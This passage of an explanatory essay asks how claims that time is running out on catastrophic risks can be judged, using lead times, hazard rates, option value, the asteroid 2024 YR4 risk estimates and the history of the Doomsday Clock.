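# Is the window for reducing catastrophic risk closing, and how can such claims be judged?

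## What it means to say that time is running out

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does harm on a very large scale, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of a major ice sheet. Researchers don't agree on how large the harm must be. Some count deaths and others include only events that threaten civilisation as a whole, so two published probabilities may describe different things. People who warn about these risks often add that the window for preventing the harm is closing, and that a decision that would work this year may come too late in five years.

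Two such claims appeared in 2025. In September, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter, urged governments to agree on prohibitions for the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". In October, Global Tipping Points (2025), a report by 160 authors, examined climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system goes on changing by itself. It warned that the window for preventing some of them "is rapidly closing".

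The sentences are nearly interchangeable, but the grounds for them differ a good deal. The climate claim rests on physical thresholds, expressed in degrees, and on measured global temperature (about 1.4°C of warming when the report came out). The AI letter rests on a forecast by experts that meaningful human control will get harder in the coming years. It gives no point at which control becomes impossible, and the date it contains, the end of 2026, is when its organisers want an agreement in place. To judge either claim, a reader has to know what would make it true, which requires a few definitions.

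### The window and the lead time

The point of no return is the moment after which a given protective measure no longer works. The lead time is how long that measure takes from decision to effect. The window is what remains after subtracting the lead time, that is, the time left in which starting to act can still prevent the harm or greatly reduce it:

window = time to the point of no return − lead time

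Suppose a coastal town expects the sea to overtop its old wall in ten years, and a new wall takes six years to build. The town has four years to decide. After that it can still start building, but the sea will overtop the old wall before the new one is finished.

Climate scientists have published something close to this definition. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, a commentary from 2019, define urgency as τ/T, where τ is the time people need to react to an alert and T is the time left to avoid the bad outcome. They multiply urgency by risk (probability p times damage D) to get a measure of emergency:

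E = p × D × τ/T

They write that "we have lost control" when τ is longer than T, which is the same condition as a window below zero. When τ is shorter than T, the ratio and the subtraction can give quite different impressions. The town's ratio is 0.6, and so is the ratio for a measure that takes six weeks when ten weeks remain, but the town has four years to decide and the other decision-maker has four weeks. The subtraction is more useful for planning because it shows this difference.

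"Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against" estimates that the time left to intervene may already be close to zero, while bringing net emissions to zero would take at least thirty years. If so, the window closed decades ago. The paper does not conclude that action is pointless, because even if an ice sheet is past saving, the speed of its melting depends on how far the warming goes. It would take perhaps ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C, and less than a thousand above 2°C. A point of no return therefore applies to one measure and one harm. It may be too late to save the ice sheet but not too late to slow the flooding, so a warning can be checked only if it specifies the measure and the harm.

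Lead times change too. Vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries in the COVID-19 pandemic and almost two years in the mpox outbreak, according to *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), a news release from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank set up to track preparedness. For a country that relies on vaccines, those extra months shorten the window by the same amount, even if the virus spreads no faster. Some of the lead time is political. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but a year later governments still had not settled its annex on sharing pathogen samples and their benefits. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark pointed out in *The World Cannot Wait to Prepare for New Pandemic Threats* that the agreement cannot go forward to ratification without the annex.

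### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that time is running out may mean that the danger is growing, or in technical terms that the hazard rate is rising. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board makes this kind of claim when it warns that outbreaks of infectious disease are becoming more frequent and more damaging. A rising hazard rate makes each year without protection more dangerous than the last. That is a reason to act quickly, but strictly speaking it is not a closing window, because it does not set a date after which protection stops working.

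Another speaker may mean that a fixed date is getting nearer, such as the expiry of a treaty, the passage of a comet, or the exhaustion of a limited stock like a carbon budget. Since every future date gets nearer, anyone judging the claim has to check whether a way of reducing the risk really stops working on that date, and whether it takes so long to prepare that the date already matters.

The claim can also be that the same effort will achieve less later. A fire that one person can put out in the first minute needs a brigade half an hour later. The AI letter's prediction that control will become "increasingly difficult" is a claim of this kind. Such predictions are hard to test because that requires comparing what the same effort would achieve at two different times, and people rarely make the same effort twice.

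A window can also be political. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon used "policy window" to describe a short period in which governments are ready to take up a proposal. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, explains the idea through Kingdon's three "streams": officials recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution, and the political mood is favourable. These streams are usually separate. A crisis or a persistent advocate may bring them together, but a crisis alone does not guarantee it. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a disaster depends on the policy field and on how well organised the interested groups already are.

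This kind of attention can disappear quickly. In the United States, support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. A policy window can open again, so missing one is less final than the collapse of an ice sheet. The chapter quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

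Hazard, date, leverage and attention need not change together. The Independent Panel's *The road to the 2026 UN High-Level Meeting* (2025) reports that political commitment to pandemic preparedness "has faded in recent years", while the risk is increasing because of climate change, biodiversity loss and gaps in biosecurity. On climate, warming is approaching further thresholds, but Global Tipping Points also reports a "radical acceleration" since 2023 in the uptake of solar power and electric vehicles. If that makes clean technology cheaper, a given sum spent on cutting emissions buys more than it used to, although less time remains. The day after an earthquake, people pay far more attention to earthquakes, although the long-run hazard may be much the same as it was the week before.

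What to do depends on which of the four a speaker has in mind. If attention is about to fade, it makes sense to push through whatever proposal is ready this month. If the hazard is growing over decades, building institutions that last is better than passing a hasty bill. People can use "the window is closing" to argue for either course.

### Losing three years in one

A year later, surveyors in the town with the old sea wall give a new estimate that the sea will overtop the wall in seven years. The new wall still takes six years to build.

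| | Time to the point of no return | Lead time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| A year later, had the estimate held | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| A year later, with the new estimate | 7 years | 6 years | 1 year |

The estimated window has shrunk by three years in one year. One of those three years is the time that passed, and it would have been lost even without a new survey. The other two come from the new estimate. The world may have changed, because the sea began to rise faster or a storm damaged the wall. Or only knowledge may have changed, because someone found an error in the old survey's measurement of the wall's height.

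The town should act on the new figure in both cases, but only a change in the world is evidence that the danger has grown. The two explanations also lead to different expectations for next year. Correcting a misread height changes the estimate once, but if the sea is rising faster, the next survey may shorten the estimate again. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from "four, then one" and expect the window to be gone in four months.

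Underlying risk is the danger set by the state of the world, whatever anyone knows or believes about it. Perceived risk is the danger as people judge it, which includes everything from public worry to an expert's calculated probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls an extreme example from the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk for the same shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, a thousand times higher.

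Perceived risk can also change while the underlying hazard stays the same. Around 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, thought large and abrupt shifts in the climate system likely only if warming exceeded 5°C. By 2019, its reports pointed to tipping points at 1 to 2°C. Lenton and colleagues plot the falling estimate alongside the rising global temperature, and the gap between the lines narrows from both sides. The temperature rise was a physical change, but the estimate fell mostly because scientists revised their understanding of ice that had presumably been just as fragile before.

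In a more lopsided case, a forecast about AI shortened mostly because forecasters changed their minds, and only slightly because time passed. Toby Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* cites the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for how long it will take to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area. Within five years, the figure fell from about 50 years to about 5. The passage of time accounts for 5 of those 45 years, and forecasters' revisions account for the other 40. Some of that revision must reflect events, such as progress that few had expected, and some must reflect the correction of an old mistake. The forecasts alone don't show how much is due to each.

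A forecaster who can already tell that next year's estimate will be lower has a reason to lower this year's, so a run of falling estimates is not in itself a reason to expect another fall. If the estimates do fall predictably, that suggests the forecasters have been slow to absorb what they know, and it is only indirect evidence about the danger.

### What a hazard rate adds up to

Yearly hazards look small and accumulate. If the hazard rate is h and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in n years is

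1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through all n years. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the risk over ten years is 4.9%. At 1% a year, it is 9.6%. Doubling the hazard slightly less than doubles the total because only the first occurrence counts. If the hazard rises in equal steps from 0.5% in the first year to 1% in the tenth, the total is about 7.3%.

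Over a century, the constant annual hazard of 0.5% gives a 39% chance of catastrophe. The danger is not growing, because people who get through the first ten years safely face a 4.9% chance over the next ten, the same as before. A 39% chance by the end of the century may be a very good reason to act, but it doesn't show whether the danger is rising, and a long horizon can make almost any hazard seem to be growing. Evidence that time is running out in the sense of a growing danger has to show that h itself has gone up.

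### Base rates and trends

One source of such evidence is the record of past events. A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Base rates work well for commercial aviation because there are so many flights that a large change in safety would soon become visible. Price starts from roughly 100,000 flights a day and assumes three serious accidents a year, which comes to about one accident in 10 million flights.

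The shuttle shows how little a short safety record can prove. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79%, so the clean record was hardly any evidence against them. When the programme ended in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two crews, about one flight in 68. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate and far above the managers' target of 1 in 100,000, at which the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be roughly one in a million.

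Even there the choice of reference class matters. Someone estimating the risk on that January morning in 1986 could have counted all crewed rockets, all shuttle launches, or only launches in cold weather. The engineers who argued against flying worried that cold would stiffen the rubber seals, but there was very little record of launches in freezing weather. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer examples, and no formula settles that trade-off.

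A more basic problem with using base rates to detect change is that they are averages over a period. Splitting the period in two doesn't help much with rare events, because there is almost nothing to compare. The chance of going fifty years without a catastrophe is 77.8% if the hazard is 0.5% a year and 60.5% if it is 1%. Fifty years without one therefore favours the lower figure only slightly, and the danger could easily double halfway through without leaving a trace in the record. A base rate gives a starting estimate of how large a risk is, but it is often close to useless for judging whether the risk is rising.

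Trend evidence consists of repeated measurements of one quantity, such as temperature, forest cover or the yearly number of outbreaks. It can reveal a change long before there is any data on the catastrophe itself. The method of measurement has to stay the same, however. If more countries test for more diseases, the count of outbreaks will rise even if outbreaks are no more common. The quantity also has to bear on the danger, and that link usually rests on theory, so a steep trend in the quantity does not by itself show that the danger is rising.

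Estimating how much time is left also requires knowing where the threshold lies. Lenton and colleagues report that about 17% of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared since 1970, and that estimates of the tipping point range from 20% to 40% of forest cover lost. At the average pace of those five decades, the lower threshold was about nine years away and the higher one more than sixty. Because the trend is well measured, nearly all of the uncertainty about the time left comes from the threshold, and more years of deforestation data would do little to reduce it.

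### Errors in both directions

With evidence this incomplete, people will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes fail to warn of real dangers. One error is usually worse than the other. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas: an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He concludes that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. An obvious objection is that this rule would justify stopping anything if someone could describe a terrible enough outcome, however far-fetched. Price accepts this as a reasonable point about tiny probabilities, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

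False alarms use up money, effort and trust. Ord expects that when people attach a single year to a forecast about AI, the year will pass without incident and the public will dismiss them and everyone associated with them, even if they had called the date only one possibility among many.

Economists can describe the value of waiting more exactly. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice that Fisher (1997) later restated compactly in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a piece of land now, in a second period, or never. Development is irreversible. Nobody yet knows how valuable the undeveloped land will be, but the owner will find out before the second period begins.

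Some invented numbers show how it works. Say developed land will yield 60 in the second period, and untouched land either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who takes no account of learning compares 60 with an average of 50 and prefers to develop. An owner who keeps the land and looks first will preserve it for 100 half the time and develop it for 60 the other half, an average of 80. The difference, 20, is the option value of waiting. Developing at once makes sense only if it brings in more than 20 extra during the first period. Writing P and D for the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E for an average over what might happen,

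option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This value can never be negative, since choosing after seeing the outcome is at least as good as choosing before. Even an owner who is not cautious by temperament can gain from waiting, but Fisher notes that postponing the decision gains nothing if no new information will emerge.

People have used this reasoning on both sides of arguments about catastrophe, because both sides involve irreversible steps. Letting a glacier go is irreversible, and so is spending money on concrete. The OECD makes the general point that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. The town therefore has a reason to wait before building its wall and a reason not to let the deadline pass. Which reason should prevail depends on whether the town can learn more before the window closes. A three-year study of the sea bed would finish in time if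 the window were four years, but if it were one year, waiting for better evidence would amount to deciding against the wall.

Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses remain. He may be right that certainty will come too late, but partial learning can happen sooner. Metaculus forecasters changed their forecasts substantially in five years, and partial learning of this kind has option value too.

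Different kinds of work are also best done at different times, so the choice is wider than acting now or waiting. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord considered efforts to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He began with a reason for delay that he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to foresee what form it will take, so someone who spends a decade on a specific safeguard may find that it addressed the wrong problem or that others would have built it anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

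But he also gave several reasons to start early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and organisations, once improved, stay useful for years. An hour spent recruiting others may produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding staff cannot remove the wait. He was least sure of this last reason, and noted that the business examples he knew of ran to a couple of years at most. He advised building general resources first and turning to direct work on particular dangers as they came closer. So as a threat approaches, leverage can fall for one kind of work while rising for another.

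That advice assumed that decades remained. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. In 2026 his own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, which is 12 years away. The people and the definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it contrasts with the Metaculus figures. The time remaining fell by 14 years, 12 because time passed and only 2 because the estimate moved earlier. By the reasoning of the earlier essay, direct work should have a larger share now. Ord still recommends projects that take years to pay off, such as founding research fields and training students, because he considers it credible that such AI could arrive anywhere from 3 to 100 years from now.

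## How the estimated risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and fell

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, so learning more about it doesn't change where it is going. This makes asteroids a good example of how new knowledge alone can change an estimate of risk. A survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Early estimates put its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilisation. The rock that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 metres wide and damaged more than 7,200 buildings.

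The asteroid orbits the Sun about once every four years, which would bring it back near Earth in 2028 and 2032. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS, a centre in Italy, calculate impact risks independently. All three soon estimated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). The probability passed 1% on 27 January. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, through which observatories and space agencies coordinate, notified the United Nations for the first time outside an exercise. The estimates peaked on 18 February at 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) and 2.3% (NEODyS), and within a week NASA's had fallen to 0.004%.

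The Moon's turn came next. Its probability climbed while Earth's collapsed, as Borzych's review and the updates in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* record:

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth (NASA) | Chance of hitting the Moon (NASA) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 29 January | 1.3% | |
| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
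| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| 3 June | none | 4.3% |
| After the Webb observations of 18 and 26 February 2026 | none | none |

The asteroid stayed on the same orbit throughout. Sunlight nudges it a little, but de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the main effect of this kind widens the uncertainty about its 2032 position by only 5%. The risk estimate changed as astronomers made more and better measurements. It peaked on 18 February, after a week in which the full Moon had made the sky too bright to observe the asteroid. NASA's calculation that day added only two new positions, one from New Mexico and one from the Canary Islands.

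Radar or older images might have prevented the alarm. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the giant Arecibo dish would probably have ruled out an impact early on, but Arecibo had collapsed in 2020. In 2004 the estimated impact risk for the larger asteroid Apophis reached almost 3% before images taken three months earlier ended the alert, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. They searched archives back to 1998 for 2024 YR4 and found nothing usable from earlier years. A later paper, *2024 YR4* (2026), reports a compelling candidate in survey images from 2016. If that faint dot is the same object, evidence that could have settled the matter was already in an archive eight years before the asteroid was discovered.

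### Why the probability rose before it fell

By late January astronomers knew the shape of the orbit well, but not exactly when the asteroid would reach the place where it crosses Earth's path. Its possible positions on the day formed a long, thin strip, with Earth somewhere along it. If the uncertainty along the strip follows a bell curve, the chance of a hit is roughly

P ≈ w/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

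where w is the width of the target, d is the distance by which the asteroid will really miss, and σ is the uncertainty (the standard deviation of the bell curve). As σ shrinks, the first factor grows, because Earth takes up a larger share of a shorter strip. The exponential factor shrinks, because Earth lies further out in the tail of the curve. Take an asteroid that is going to miss by eight target widths:

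| σ | First factor | Exponential factor | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.007% |

The miss distance is 8 in every row, but as measurements improve, the probability first rises sixfold and then falls almost to zero. It peaks at about 0.24 × w/d, when σ equals d, so the estimated risk peaks higher for closer misses.

The formula treats d as known, but astronomers have to use their best estimate of it, which changes. Measured along the strip, 2024 YR4 will pass about 280,000 km from Earth's centre, and the impact zone is 16,400 km wide. With those values the formula never goes above 1.4%. For it to give 3.1%, the best estimate in mid-February must have been within about 130,000 km of Earth, less than half the true distance. The narrowing therefore explains why the estimated risk rose and then fell, but the peak was so high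 because the estimate of d happened to be much too small.

The formula works surprisingly well for the Moon. De Wit and colleagues give the part of the strip that meant a lunar impact as 2,630 km wide. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate was about 9,800 km from the middle of that part, with a σ of 23,000 km. From these figures, the formula gives a 4.2% chance of impact, close to NASA's 4.3%. Observations by the Webb space telescope then cut σ to 720 km and shifted the best estimate by about 11,600 km, which was half of the old σ and so well within the expected range. The asteroid will pass some 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. Even if the best estimate had not moved, the smaller σ would have ruled out a collision.

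### Whether 3% was too high

According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the probability of impact "often rises at first before rapidly dropping to zero". *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) had already described the same pattern. If everyone knew on 18 February that such figures nearly always collapse, it seems paradoxical to have published 3.1% and not something close to zero.

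The 3.1% estimate already accounts for the high chance that the risk would later fall to near zero. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen, so about 3% of asteroids that reach a 3% estimate should hit Earth and the other 97% should be false alarms. Someone who lowers the figure because most such alarms prove false is counting the same fact twice.

This also means that a calibrated probability has no predictable drift, because tomorrow's figure, averaged over everything that might happen next, equals today's. If 1,000 asteroids each have a 0.5% chance of hitting, five would hit on average, and their figures have to pass 3% on the way to 100%. If the probabilities are calibrated, those five are 3% of all the asteroids that reach 3%, so about 167 reach it. Of these, 162 miss, and they produce the familiar rise and fall. The other 833 never reach 3%,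 and hardly anyone outside the field hears of them. A rise followed by a fall is therefore typical of near misses seen in hindsight, but at 0.5% the odds were five to one against ever reaching 3%.

A probability that doesn't drift on average can still be more likely to rise than to fall. An asteroid with a 0.55% impact probability could have a 55% chance of going to 1% and a 45% chance of going to zero, and the average would still be 0.55%. If the probabilities are calibrated, 55% is also the highest possible chance of reaching 1% from there. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, who ran NASA's calculations, estimated a 70% chance that 2024 YR4's impact probability would pass 1%, but NASA's figure was no higher than 0.55% as late as 21 January. So either his forecast was somewhat too high or the published probability was somewhat too low. The second seems quite possible, since ESA and NEODyS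 were soon at 0.99% and 0.89%, and the three teams met on 22 January to work out why their figures differed.

By 4 February the outlook had reversed. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) presented simulations in which the probability of impact would most likely fall below 0.1%, but could rise above 20% in the worst case. This pattern is expected of a small calibrated probability, because a large chance of a small fall balances a small chance of a large rise.

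It is hard to check whether these figures are calibrated. *A posteriori reading of Virtual Impactors impact probability* objects that the number changes with every batch of observations, which leaves it unclear which value should count. In principle any of them can, as long as asteroids are compared at the same stage, but there are very few to compare. Apophis and 2024 YR4 both came close to 3% and both turned out to be misses, but calibrated figures would give two misses 94% of the time. Farnocchia's slides offer an indirect check from the base rate. Asteroids of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if one in a hundred alerts at the 1% level is real, such alerts should come about once in 50 years. One in the past two decades or so is compatible with that rate, but also with many others.

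Waiting for certainty can also leave too little time to act. *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014) simulated a single survey with fairly imprecise measurements. Even if the survey found a 300-metre asteroid a month before impact and photographed it every night, the estimated probability of impact might not reach 100% until a few days before it hit.

### Launch dates and the time to build a spacecraft

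The actual risk from 2024 YR4 never grew, but the case did have real windows, some of them short, including one for observing the asteroid. Ground-based telescopes last detected it on 23 March 2025, Webb could observe it until 11 May, and it would not be visible from the ground again until mid-2028. If the estimated probability of impact had still been 3% when the asteroid faded, governments might have had to wait three years for a better estimate.

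Meanwhile the launch dates were approaching. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) worked them out in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, with the possible lunar impact in mind. A spacecraft that rams the asteroid changes its course most efficiently when it strikes near the asteroid's closest point to the Sun, in November 2028, and for that it has to leave by July 2028. After October 2028 the job would take dozens of spacecraft. Breaking the asteroid into small, scattered pieces, by ramming it harder or with a nuclear explosion, stays possible for much longer. The study allows at least three years from approval to launch for a purpose-built reconnaissance craft. If the other missions have the same lead time, the deadlines for approval are these:

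| Mission | Last practical launch | Last date for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ramming, to deflect | July 2028 | July 2025 |
| Reconnaissance, best dates | late 2028 | late 2025 |
| Nuclear explosion, to break up | late 2031 | late 2028 |
| Ramming, to break up | April 2032 | April 2029 |

On the day the estimated risk peaked, the window for approving a deflection mission was about five months. Deflection and the best reconnaissance flights both had to be approved before the asteroid was visible from the ground again in 2028, so waiting for that year's observations would have ruled out both. A decision to break up the asteroid could have waited for those observations, but with only months to spare. If a spacecraft takes five years to build, the window for deflection closed in 2023, before anyone had seen the asteroid.

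Hibberd and Eubanks (2025) sound more hopeful about deflection in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*. They find that a spacecraft of only tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched between late 2027 and late 2028, could shift the asteroid by 1,000 km before it returned in 2032. Barbee and colleagues don't dispute that a small push is enough, but they worry that it could break the asteroid apart. Its mass could be anything from about 50,000 to 700,000 tonnes, and an impact strong enough to deflect it if it is heavy might shatter it if it is light, sending fragments towards the Moon. They judge deflection impractical because there was not enough time to send one spacecraft to measure the mass, then design a second and launch it by July 2028. Preventing an Earth impact would have been harder still, since the zone to be avoided is about six times as wide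 as the Moon's.

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies discuss how to respond to such threats, decided on 5 February 2025 to wait until late April or early May before recommending anything. Farnocchia likewise told Scientific American, in *'City Killer' Asteroid's Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025), that serious talk of deflection was "premature". Given a three-year build, waiting was the right choice, but only by a small margin. It would provide most of the information available before 2028, and in early May there would still have been about two months to approve a deflection mission.

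If the estimated risk had stayed at 3%, starting work on a mission would have been easy to defend. In an invented example, preparing a mission until the next good observation costs $50 million, finishing it costs another $1 billion, and success prevents $10 billion of damage. At a 3% risk, preparation gives a 3% chance of saving $9 billion net, which is worth $270 million on average. At 0.004%, the same preparation is worth $360,000. The break-even point is about 0.6%. A fair objection is that much of the zone at risk was open ocean and seven years is plenty of time to evacuate a city, both of which raise the break-even point. But a probability well below 50% can still justify starting when stopping later costs little and a missed launch date can't be made up.

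Some preparations need few resources. NASA's OSIRIS-APEX spacecraft, already in flight towards Apophis, could have flown past 2024 YR4 in November 2028 after a tiny change of speed in June 2027, but it would have had to give up its planned stay at Apophis. Using an existing spacecraft removes most of the lead time. The Webb observations needed even fewer resources and provided the answer two years earlier. They came too late for a decision on deflection, but long before anyone had to decide whether to break the asteroid up.

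### Finding asteroids without moving them

What happened to 2024 YR4 in two months has been happening to near-Earth asteroids as a group for decades. Astronomers now know of more than 42,000, and *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives these estimates of how complete the search is:

| Diameter | Share found |
|---|---|
| About 1 km and larger | about 95% |
| 140 m to 1 km | about 40% |
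| 45 to 140 m | about 10% |

Other estimates of the share found differ. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites 88% for near-Earth asteroids above 1 km and 38% for all those above 140 metres, while *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives roughly 47% for the latter. The totals come from models because some asteroids haven't been discovered, and astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness. By all the estimates, the search is nearly complete for the largest asteroids but far from complete for those the size of 2024 YR4.

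*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* estimates that asteroids above 140 metres strike about once in 11,000 years, which is a 0.9% chance per century. If astronomers have found 47% of them and none of those will hit this century, the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 53%, and the estimate for the century falls to about 0.5%, even though no asteroid has changed course. Nobody could have known in advance that the search would lower the estimate, because it might have found an asteroid on a collision course, which would have raised the estimate towards 100%.

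Better surveys will also cause more scares. Borzych notes that in past decades astronomers would have missed an object like 2024 YR4 or lost it before they could work out its orbit. NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope and the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. More frequent alerts in the 2030s will therefore be poor evidence that the risk from asteroids has risen.

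Searching for asteroids reduces the actual danger only when it finds one that is going to hit, early enough to act. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated asteroids on a collision course with Earth. In the simulations, Rubin found about 80% of those above 140 metres before impact and 50% of those between 50 and 140 metres. It found only 39% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one more than a year before impact, and a purpose-built reconnaissance craft takes three years to build.

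## The Doomsday Clock and other overall assessments

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight on 28 January 2025, the day after the estimated chance of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1%. Three teams independently calculated the asteroid figure, which was the probability of one event on one day, whereas the Clock is a single panel's judgement of every human-made danger that might destroy civilisation. The Clock is probably the best-known claim that time is running out, so it matters whether a new setting is evidence that the danger has changed.

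### Who moves the hand

Scientists who had helped develop the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. The Clock began as the cover of its June 1947 issue. *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), TRANSCEND Media Service's repost of answers to common questions by Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, describes how the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed it. Langsdorf had listened to her husband's fellow physicists argue about the bomb. She thought of using the symbol for uranium, then drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to get atomic weapons under control. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

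Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, decided every move of the Clock until he died in 1973. The board of directors then took over, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Its Science and Security Board, made up of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, now decides. It consults a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Benedict wrote that the specialists follow figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and also consider what leaders, citizens and institutions are doing about the dangers. She gave no rule for converting these factors into minutes to midnight, and critics complain that the Bulletin has none.

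The hand has moved 27 times. The main settings and the reasons for them come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) and, for the latest, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026):

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
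| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers seem eager to avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Regional wars; French and Chinese nuclear weapons |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US–Soviet dialogue almost stops |
| 1990 | 10 minutes | Eastern Europe leaves Soviet control |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in arsenals |
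| 1995 | 14 minutes | Hopes of further disarmament fade |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Arms talks; climate agreement in Copenhagen |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Leaders' failure to address the largest threats |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers; information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
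| 2025 | 89 seconds | Existing trends continue |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry; collapsing international understandings |

The clock's largest move in minutes came in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that greatly reduced their strategic weapons and took most of their missiles and bombers off hair-trigger alert. The directors argued about how far back to set the clock, and chose a time outside the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes this choice as a symbol of the "euphoria" that many people felt at having survived 45 years without a nuclear exchange.

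On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight and blamed a "failure of leadership". New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was due to expire nine days later, and three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025. The Bulletin also listed record levels of carbon dioxide, the decline of public health expertise in the United States, and the use of AI by armed forces, among other trends. It urged the United States and Russia to resume talks on their arsenals, and urged both countries and China to discuss guidelines for military AI.

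### A scale without units

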